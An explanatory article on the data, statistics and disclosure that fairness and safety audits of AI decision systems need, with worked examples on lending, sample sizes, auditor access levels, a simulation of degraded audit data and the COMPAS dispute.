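# Data and Disclosure for Fairness and Safety Testing of AI Decision Systems

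## What a fairness or safety test needs from data and reports

An AI decision system is software whose scores, rankings, classifications or actions determine, or help determine, what happens to people. Employers use them to sort job applications, lenders to estimate who will repay, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, and police to compare a face on camera with a file of photographs. Software that drives a car is also an AI decision system, because its actions affect people on the road.

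Testing these systems consists largely of counting. A fairness test counts decisions and errors separately for different groups of people, usually groups that differ in a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts discrimination). A safety test counts failures and compares them with how much the system was used. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but the data are harder to get because the organisations that build and run the systems hold most of them. Testing therefore depends heavily on the disclosure regime, the laws, rules or voluntary schemes that determine what a developer or user must reveal about a system, and to whom.

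### Who does the testing

Developers test their own systems first, and even they can lack what they need. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people on four AI projects at a large South American software company. They described improvised methods, pressure to ship quickly and too little data on under-represented groups. The study covers only one company, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer can already answer questions about its system's fairness.

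A paid auditor is a firm that the developer or the user hires under a contract that sets out what the audit will cover. An external tester neither works for the developer or user nor takes money from them, and can be a regulator, university researcher, journalist or non-profit. Authors use different terms for these roles, so a reader of any audit should check who paid for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), for example, calls the paid auditor an "external auditor" and the external tester a "third-party auditor".

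Testers who are more independent of a system's developer tend to have less access to the system. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), in-house teams may see the whole system, while outside researchers often rely on sending inputs to the finished product and examining the outputs.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a lender tests a scoring tool on 1,200 applicants. The tool flags applicants it rates as likely to default. In normal use the lender would refuse the flagged applicants and approve the rest, but during the trial it lends to everyone to learn who repays. The figures are invented.

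| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 450 | 72 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 50 | 8 |
| Flagged, repaid | 300 | 72 |
| Flagged, defaulted | 200 | 48 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here an approval. It is 50% in group A (500 of 1,000) and 40% in group B (80 of 200). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, which gives 0.8 for group B. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. One fewer approval in group B would bring its ratio below that threshold.

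The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here the people who repay, that the tool wrongly flags. The tool flagged 300 of the 750 people who repay in group A (40%) and 72 of the 144 in group B (50%), so a reliable borrower is more likely to be refused in group B.

A score is calibrated across groups if the predicted outcome is equally common among people with the same score in each group. Among flagged applicants, 40% default in both group A (200 of 500) and group B (48 of 120). Among applicants not flagged, 10% default in both groups. The tool is therefore calibrated across the two groups, but its false positive rates are still unequal. This conflict became famous in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

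To calculate a selection rate, a tester needs to know only who applied and who was selected. False positive rates and calibration also require data on outcomes, which is more problematic.

### What the data must contain

The people in the test should resemble the people the system is used on. A hospital tool that performs well on patients at a city teaching hospital may do worse in a rural clinic where patients are older and arrive later in their illness. One developer told de Souza Santos and colleagues that, for this reason, they had tried to build a database that reflected Brazil's ethnic diversity. Cen and Alur also note that nobody can define an audit's error rates without some assumption about where the test cases come from.

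The records have to include protected attributes. If the lender never asked about group membership, the two columns of the table merge into one, with 580 approvals among 1,200 applicants, and the tester can't see any gap. Partial records can be worse than none. If 50 of the 200 people in group B decline to state their group, and all 50 were refused, the tester sees 80 approvals among 150 people, a selection rate of 53%, and concludes that the tool favours group B.

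A test also needs an outcome label, the recorded fact against which a tester judges a prediction. The label may be only a proxy for what matters. Rearrest, for example, reflects what police did as well as what the person did. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* notes that health data sometimes use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. If one group gets less treatment for the same illness, a tool can predict cost perfectly and still understate that group's need. The paper therefore recommends that dataset owners record who chose the labels, how they were generated, and which ones carry a high risk of bias.

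More data of the same kind will not fix bad labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that purely observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or from a real difference. Telling the two apart takes people who know the field, and sometimes a study designed for the purpose.

A test also has to specify the software version and the decision threshold, the score at which the system flags somebody. If a hospital raises the threshold because a warning tool sounds too often, the same model will give fewer false alarms but miss more patients. The vendor's test at the old threshold then no longer describes how the tool performs on the ward. An update that retrains the model also makes earlier test results out of date.

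### Selective labels

The lender in the table lent to everyone, but real lenders turn down the applicants they flag, so a real file would not show which of them would have repaid. If all 500 flagged people in group A would have defaulted, the group's false positive rate is zero. If all would have repaid, it is 500 out of 950, or 53%. For group B, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 63%, so the gap between the groups could be large in either direction.

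The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that person would have failed to appear in court or committed another crime, which are the outcomes that bail risk tools predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for cases that screeners sent on for investigation.

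The missing data limit some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. If the software would have rejected someone the officers approved, the company could check whether that borrower had repaid, but if it would have approved someone the officers rejected, there was no loan to check. The company could therefore use its data to show that the software avoided bad loans, but not that it widened access to credit, which is of more interest to applicants.

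Some of this can be recovered by design. D’Amour sets out results by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a trial that randomly assigns cases to human decision-makers with or without AI advice. The trial identifies the difference in decision quality between the two arms exactly, provided that a person's outcome depends only on the decision and not on how anyone reached it. Software deciding alone is another matter, and there the data yield only bounds. In the simplest case the distance between the upper and lower bound is

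$$(1+\ell)\times P(\text{human refuses, software approves})$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of wrongly refusing a person relative to the cost of wrongly approving one. If the two errors cost the same and 10% of applicants fall into the disputed set, the bounds lie 0.2 apart. Combining both arms of the trial narrows them, but does not close them.

A single figure needs further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, whether the data include a person's outcome is effectively random, and that every kind of person has some chance of inclusion. The first assumption fails if a judge reacts to something in the courtroom that is never recorded. A test that reports error rates from such data relies on an assumption of this kind, whether or not the report states it.

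### How many people are enough

Even perfect records can be too few. Two quantities settle how many a tester needs. The significance level is the chance of announcing a gap where none exists, conventionally 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, conventionally 80%. For two groups of equal size with true selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula, which at those settings becomes

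$$n \text{ per group} = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With rates of 50% and 40%, the fraction is 0.49 divided by 0.01, or 49. Multiplying it by about 7.85 gives 385 people in each group. Because the fraction divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Distinguishing 50% from 45% takes 1,562 people per group.

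Groups are seldom equal in size. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator, uses a version of the formula that divides the larger group's term by the ratio of the group sizes. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants and has the 40% rate, the ratio is 49 to 1 and the required sample is about 193 people from the minority. That is fewer than the 385 needed when the groups are equal, because the majority's rate is known almost exactly. But with 49 other applicants for each person from the minority, the tester needs about 9,600 applicants in all, which an employer that hires for 300 posts a year may never get.

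The convention of 80% power is also questionable. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it for behavioural research because he considered a false alarm about four times as serious as a miss, and Naqvi and colleagues stress that he did not intend it as a universal rule. It is far from obvious that missing real discrimination is only a quarter as serious as a false alarm about it. Asking for 90% power raises the required sample from 385 to 515 per group. At 80% power, running ten comparisons with the usual correction to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% raises it from 385 to 653.

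Testing intersections, such as older Black women, makes the groups even smaller. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how extreme a small group's results must be to count as evidence at the 5% level. If a system turns down 30% of people overall, at least six refusals in a group of ten count as evidence of a disadvantage. If it turns down half, the group needs nine refusals. If it turns down 90%, a group of fewer than 35 people is too small to provide that evidence, even if the system refuses everyone in it. Hiring tools that pass only a few applicants in a hundred have refusal rates above 90%.

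The largest gaps in a fairness audit can be the least certain. *KAISEN* (2026), a clinical audit, tested risk models for 16 diseases and found its largest gaps at intersections of attributes, such as race combined with insurance status, which averaged 0.703 on its disparity measure. But the smallest of those intersections held 30 to 45 patients, and the audit had planned no significance test for them, so it does not present these gaps as findings. Among single attributes, food security had a smaller gap than race (0.185 compared with 0.274), but its gap was significant in all 16 diseases, while the gap for race was significant in 11.

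A report should give the size of a gap together with its uncertainty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes one way to do this, the "significant excess," which is the distance between zero and the near end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the lender's table, the gap in selection rates is 10 points with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 17.5, so the excess is about 2.5 points. Sampling noise does not plausibly explain that part of the gap. The excess should not replace the gap, since an excess of zero can result from a fair system or a tiny sample.

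### Exposure and the rule of three

A count of failures is of little use without exposure, the amount of use that turns the count into a rate. If two hospitals' tools each missed six cases of sepsis last year, and one hospital had 600 cases and the other 60, the miss rates are 1% and 10%. The denominator has to fit the claim. It can be miles driven for a car or searches for a face matcher, but for missed diagnoses it should be the number of patients who had the disease, not all patients seen.

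The failure count is often zero. This only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, though developers like to present it as proof of safety. By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives $p$ of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$.

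*Missing data as data* credits the rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and the rule is used mostly in drug safety. The planners of *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients suffered liver harm, the true rate would lie below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. The same formula also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. To claim fewer than one failure in a million uses with the same confidence, a developer needs three million uses without a failure.

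The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, and their smaller samples give weaker bounds. Ten thousand face searches without a false match put the overall false match rate below 0.03%. If only 200 of those searches involved women over 60, the upper bound for them is 1.5%, fifty times as high. Updating the software halfway through also restarts the count, unless someone can argue that the update doesn't affect the failure being tested.

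All this assumes that any failure would have been detected and reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for samples above 30, advises readers of any "zero events" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many people they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives burglary as an example: no reports from 99% of a city's residents is fair evidence that burglary is rare, but no reports from 10% is much weaker evidence. A count of zero incidents is similarly weak evidence if it depends on users choosing to complain.

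### What a report must state

An audit summary might report that a tool selects women at 0.90 times the rate of men. To check that figure, an outside reader needs to know where the records came from and which dates they cover. The reader also needs to know the inclusion rules, such as whether the auditor counted everyone who applied or only those who completed the form, as well as how many records lacked sex or outcome and how the auditor handled them.

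The group counts matter as much as the ratio. If a ratio of 0.9 comes from 18 of 40 women and 200 of 400 men, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 1.29, and the tool might be badly biased against women or somewhat biased in their favour. With a hundred times as many people at the same rates, the interval is 0.87 to 0.93. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the ratio alone. They can work out the interval from the counts, but the report should give it too. A power calculation made after the results are in is no substitute for the interval because, as Naqvi and colleagues say, it adds nothing to the test result.

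The report should also give the software version and the threshold, so that readers can tell whether the system tested is the one now in use. It should identify who paid for the work and what the tester could see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

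### Levels of access and what they support

Testers may get totals, individual records, query access to the system, access to its internals, or documentation. Each can support different claims.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate data: totals or rates for groups | Selection rates and impact ratios for the published groups | Results for other groups or intersections; whether the totals are correct |
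| Record-level data: one row for each person or event | Recalculated rates, intervals, new groupings; error rates and calibration where outcomes exist | Behaviour in cases that never arose; outcomes that nobody recorded |
| Black-box queries: sending inputs and seeing outputs, nothing more | How this particular system responds to chosen inputs, including situations yet to occur | Why the developer built it that way; rates in real use, unless the inputs match real cases |
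| Model internals: raw scores, inner activations, weights | What goes on inside the model to produce an answer; some checks that reported answers are genuine | The developer's intentions; effects on people |
| Documents: design records, training details, logs, internal test results | What the developer decided, tested and knew | How the finished system behaves, without a test of the system itself |

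The reasoning behind the lower rows comes largely from Cen and Alur. They observe that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on later choices, and so can the same training procedure or model design. An auditor who sees only these can spot warning signs but cannot tell how the system on the market behaves. That requires access to the trained model. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, the weakest form, because it exposes few trade secrets, works on any kind of model and lets the auditor try cases in advance. They doubt that an auditor needs anything stronger to test selection rates, given a realistic set of cases to run.

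They also find documents useful. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have questioned that weight by reading the procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists system logs, monitoring dashboards, internal process documents and attendance at meetings as other useful sources. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of material "outside-the-box", and argue that black-box queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

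Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared how much additional queries and access to a model's internals improve estimates of one fairness measure. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained a second network to estimate each classifier's gap in average predictions between two groups, using between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large estimating network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access helped less because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a tester can estimate it from the outputs alone.

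In the second part of the experiment, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A detector that saw only the model's yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries it had, and improved only with access to raw scores and inner layers. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That holds if the tester is querying the real system, which the tester can only assume when the developer controls the channel. The classifiers took five inputs each and real systems are far larger, so the exact figures will not carry over, but scale alone seems unlikely to make a plausible false answer detectable from outside.

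How much evidence a tester needs also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. If the audit presumes that the system complies, the auditor must gather enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and a company does best by handing over little. For example, if the lender releases only a tenth of its table, with 50 of 100 approved in group A and 8 of 20 in group B, the gap is still 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from 14 points in group B's favour to 34 points against it. The audit will then report no significant disparity. If the company instead has to show compliance, it has a strong incentive to release the full file.

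They also caution that a test can reject the presumption of compliance but cannot confirm it with statistical significance. "We found no significant bias" therefore means only that the test did not find enough evidence to reject that presumption, and a smaller group of 20 people provides very little evidence.

### A checklist

Ten questions cover the ground for any published test.

1. Do the people or situations in the test match those the system meets in use?
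2. Do the records include protected attributes, and for what share of people?
3. Does the outcome label capture the thing that matters, or a stand-in for it?
4. Does anyone know the outcomes for people whom earlier decisions screened out? If not, does the report give bounds or state its assumptions?
5. How many people are in the smallest group or intersection, and how large a gap could that number reveal?
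6. For failures, what was the exposure, and how did anyone look for them?
7. Which software version and which threshold do the results describe?
8. Does each figure come with its source, dates, inclusion rules, missing data, counts and uncertainty?
9. What access did the tester have, and is it enough for the claim?
10. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and could an external tester obtain the same material and repeat it?

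## Simulated audits with degraded data, and the COMPAS dispute

External testers often receive files that are small, incomplete or altered, and they usually can't tell how far their results differ from those the full records would give. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured this difference by simulation. They audited complete records to get the correct result, then degraded the records in ways that real auditors encounter and repeated the audit.

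### How the simulation worked

The simulated audits used two public datasets in place of an agency's files. One covers 25,835 people who left prison on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other holds census survey answers from 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance so that an agency can direct help to those who lack it.

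In each run, the researchers trained an imaginary agency's model on a random 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for the audit. They repeated this for 100 random splits and resampled the audit data 500 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the racial gap. They treated the interval from the undamaged data as the correct answer. For parole, the gap was the difference in how often the model flagged Black and white people. For insurance, it was the average of the gaps in the false positive rate and the true positive rate (the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies).

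The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access:

- confusion matrices only, which are tables counting right and wrong predictions for each group
- individual records, together with the model's predictions or the chance to query the model
- individual records without predictions, plus knowledge of the model's type and settings, so that the auditor could train a copy

The researchers then degraded the data in five ways. They shrank the sample, removed some of the model's input columns, deleted values for the disadvantaged group only, added random noise to the confusion matrices, and replaced the real records with synthetic ones.

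An audit could go wrong in three ways. It could find a gap where none existed (a type 1 error), miss a real gap (a type 2 error), or find a gap against the wrong group, which Zaccour and colleagues call a reverse error. They also recorded how many of the estimates from degraded data fell inside the baseline interval. This measure is strict because an estimate can fall just outside a narrow interval and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion.

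Both models had small racial gaps. To test larger ones, the researchers made a second version of each dataset in which they relabelled 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group. The table shows the share of estimates inside the baseline interval for auditors with individual records and predictions.

| Damage | Parole, real gap | Parole, enlarged gap | Insurance, real gap | Insurance, enlarged gap |
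|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample cut to 30% | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Sample cut to 3% | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Weakest input missing | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Six weakest inputs missing | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of key values missing for one group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing for one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic data (CTGAN generator) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
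| Synthetic data (PrivBayes generator) | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

### Small samples and missing data

In one version of the audit on the parole data, the true gap was −0.07, meaning the model flagged Black parolees 7 percentage points more often than white parolees. The gap had the opposite sign in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. An auditor with one of those samples would have reported a slight bias against white parolees.

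Those error rates are probably higher than a real auditor would face. If an auditor tested a single fixed model on data with the same racial mix as the parole data, sampling error would reverse a 7-point gap in at most about 1.5% of samples of 1,000 records and 6% of samples of 500. The simulated estimates vary more, probably because they pool 100 retrained models and resample each sample many times. But 1,000 records are still weak evidence for a 7-point gap, since the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate.

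When they tested on the same number of people, auditors who trained their own copy of the model did about as well as those who had the original model's predictions. But training the copy used 70% of their records. On the parole data, they would have needed about 160% more records than the baseline audit for 90% of their estimates to fall inside the baseline's interval.

Missing inputs affect an audit only if the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records, and not if the file already contains the model's predictions. Each model used 18 inputs. The insurance audit became unreliable after losing only the two or three weakest, while the parole audit could lose five to seven. An auditor can easily see that a file is small, but may have no list of the model's inputs and so no way to notice that one is missing.

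Missing values can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. When the researchers deleted values only for the disadvantaged group, models close to parity appeared to have a gap, and large gaps appeared smaller. Across both datasets and three measures, an average of 72% of estimates stayed inside the baseline interval when the researchers deleted 1% of that group's values in the five most important inputs, compared with 6% when they deleted 20%.

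The columns for the real gaps are a better guide than those for the enlarged gaps. The researchers enlarged the gaps by assigning race according to the model's original predictions, so almost anything that changes the predictions will weaken their link with race. This may be why losing the weakest input left 93% of estimates inside the interval for the real parole gap, but only 12% for the enlarged one. In a real biased system, the gap would come from inputs that differ between groups, so losing an irrelevant input should affect the estimates much less.

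### Noise and the privacy budget

Agencies often refuse to share records on privacy grounds. Even totals can reveal information about individuals, for instance if someone compares two tables that differ by one person. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any individual, and an agency can meet it by adding random noise to its figures. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) explains that an attacker then cannot determine with high confidence whether a particular person is in the file, however much the attacker already knows.

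In its basic form, the definition compares two files, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one person's record. For every possible set of results $R$, the publishing method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D)\in R)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in R)$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget because every further table from the same file uses up more of it. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.05. At 0.5 the factor is 1.65, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

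Zaccour and colleagues added noise to each count in the confusion matrices, using privacy budgets $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 10. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, so a budget of 0.5 typically shifts a count by about 3 people and a budget of 0.05 by about 28. In the full audit sample of about 7,750 parolees, errors of 28 per count would move the share of white parolees flagged by about 1 percentage point. In a sample of 1,000, they would move it by about 7 points, as much as the whole gap.

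The simulation results match this arithmetic. The noisy tables gave reliable answers down to a budget of about 0.05 with more than 5,000 people, but needed a budget of around 0.5 or higher with 1,000. At that level, the noise shifts the flag rate by less than 1 percentage point, which is small compared with the sampling error in any table of 1,000 people.

Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend noisy confusion matrices for routine public release, with the sample size and the budget stated. They do not think these tables can replace individual records, which let an auditor regroup people and look for the cause of a gap. Narrow groups are also a problem, because noise that barely affects the results for a group of 4,000 could obscure those for an intersection of 40 people.

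An agency could also apply differential privacy when it trains the model. When the researchers trained random forest models this way on the parole data, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to between 62% and 64%. Auditors could still test these models, but they needed larger samples, and losing inputs hampered them more. Training this way protects the people in the training data but not those in the auditor's file.

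### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are artificial records that software generates to imitate the patterns in a real file. They appeal to agencies because the auditor gets a full table to analyse, but no row describes a real person. In the simulation they performed worst of all. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested parity whether the real gap was small or large. The other three reproduced part of any gap in the real data but always understated it. PrivBayes did score 84% on one measure in the parole data, probably because the model was already close to parity on that measure and PrivBayes suggested parity regardless of the real gap.

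Yuan and Wang reach the opposite conclusion. They propose that auditors generate synthetic records from the real data as soon as it arrives, then delete the original so that they don't become a target for data thieves. They tested this on several models and three datasets, and judged the synthetic data a good approximation because fairness measures computed on it differed from those computed on the real data by less than 0.1 on average.

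Their tables do not support that judgement. In one test on US census data, the gap between women and men in how often the model predicted a high income was 0.193 in the real data but 0.011 in the synthetic data. An average error just under 0.1 is far too large when the gaps are about that size. Synthetic data can also overstate a gap. On COMPAS data, the gap between the sexes in false positive rates was 0.025 in the real data and 0.080 in the synthetic data.

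This probably happens because the generator preserves the counts for each attribute but the joint counts for only the most strongly associated pairs. If sex and income are not among those pairs, much of the link between them can be lost. Yuan and Wang report that results improve when the auditor sets the generator to preserve the link between the protected attribute and the outcome. That helps only if somebody knows, before the real file is deleted, which attributes anyone will later want to test.

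*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) also reports a favourable result, with fairness measures from synthetic data closely matching those from real data. It deals with a different problem, in which a company holds no data on protected attributes and the tester builds a complete dataset by adding data from outside sources such as a census. Synthetic data may well work in some settings, but an outside auditor who has only the synthetic file cannot tell whether it works in theirs, because checking requires the real records.

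### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated auditor always knows everyone's race and outcome, but real auditors often lack this data. Zaccour and colleagues mention Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that could not get outcome data for a welfare-fraud model because the authorities cited privacy. The newsroom could therefore compare only how often the model flagged each group.

The simulation also tests each kind of damage to the data separately, although a real file may be both small and incomplete. It covers only yes-or-no predictions and two racial groups, and it assumes that the agency provides honest figures. The researchers expect tests of intersectional groups to need at least several hundred people in each group, even when the data are otherwise perfect. For all these reasons, the results are too optimistic a guide for auditors.

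### COMPAS and the Broward County records

In the best-known external test of an AI decision system, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS using individual records with the system's scores, the second level of access in the simulation. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS, which US courts use to predict reoffending. The system rates defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe told ProPublica what kinds of factors went into the formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

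ProPublica instead got its data from public records, as it describes in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Because Florida has strong open-records laws, the reporters asked the Broward County Sheriff's Office for two years of scores. They received scores for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

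Following Northpointe's user guide, ProPublica's reporters looked at new offences within two years, which in practice meant new arrests. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of the 1,795 with no new arrest) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had been rated low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded in its 2016 article that the score was biased against Black defendants.

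The 95% interval for the gap in false positive rates runs from about 18 to 25 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The choice of threshold does not explain it either, because Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), which uses the same Georgia parole data as the simulation, proposes making significance tests a standard part of such audits.

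Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The company looked at positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a higher-risk score who go on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own count, this was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A higher-risk score therefore meant a similar likelihood of reoffending for either group, which Northpointe took as evidence that the score was fair. It also complained that ProPublica's error tables left out overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups.

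### The error in the two-year file

ProPublica published its data, and researchers adopted the file as a standard test for new fairness methods. Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which the county had scored people and found a mistake. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and did not belong in a two-year study. ProPublica had removed such people only if they had no new arrest, so the file contained 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded.

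Removing them cuts the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect by race is as follows.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding holds despite the mistake. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who had no new arrest, and the mistake added none of those. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores as the ones who belonged in the file (62% medium or high, compared with 63%).

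Northpointe's figures change more. PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to 52%, so nearly half of the people with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years. The racial gap in PPV also widens, from about 4 points to about 6. The 4-point gap in the original file could, just barely, have been due to chance, but the 95% interval in the corrected file is roughly 2 to 10 points, so PPV was probably not quite equal. The gap is still far smaller than the one in false positive rates, and it runs in the opposite direction, because Black defendants with a higher-risk score were more likely to have a new arrest than white defendants with one.

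### Why both sides could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a simple counting argument to show that, except in special cases, the two measures cannot both be equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

Take a group of $N$ people, of whom a share $p$ reoffend. This share is the base rate. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, so the number it correctly flags is

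$$TP = pN(1-FNR)$$

PPV is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, so each correct flag comes with $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false ones. The number of false flags is

$$FP = pN(1-FNR)\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) divides this by the number of people who do not reoffend, $(1-p)N$. The $N$ cancels, leaving

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups, and that 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means it also flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 17%. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to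 be flagged in the first group, even though nobody has treated the groups differently and a flag is equally predictive in both.

A designer can shift the inequality from one error rate to another but can't remove it. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 17% while keeping PPV at 0.6, the score would have to flag only about 26% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in the other group. The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and neither was true in Broward County. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores, without assuming a single threshold.

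ProPublica's figures fit the formula exactly, as they must, because it only rearranges the table. Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were about 1.6 times those of white defendants, while their false positive rate was 1.9 times as high. The rest of the gap arose because the score flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raises the false positive rate. Its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this effect. Some imbalance was mathematically unavoidable, but not the particular one that COMPAS had.

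### What better data would have settled

Some of the dispute was about facts already recorded somewhere. Barenstein could find the sampling mistake only because ProPublica had released individual records. Northpointe's researchers used the same files in their reply and missed the mistake. Better identifiers would have reduced the matching errors, and national records would have included arrests outside Florida.

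ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Differences in other questionnaire answers might account for this. The reporters did not have those answers, which would have helped explain the finding, as would the vendor's formula. Even with the answers, people could disagree about which ones a court may hold against a defendant, such as whether either of the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison.

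No disclosure could have supplied the base rates of offending that the argument needs, because the data record arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes this point against the usual defence of COMPAS. It argues that reliable figures exist only for arrests, so nobody has shown that the groups differ in offending as the arrest data suggest. If police arrest some Black people who have done nothing wrong, the table may count some false positives as correct predictions.

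They also argue that making the score fairer need not reduce public safety, because a change that makes it worse at predicting arrests might leave it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime. That is possible, but the same lack of data makes it hard to verify. The objection doesn't affect Chouldechova's formula, which holds for any outcome the tester chooses, but it does change how much the measured base rates can justify.

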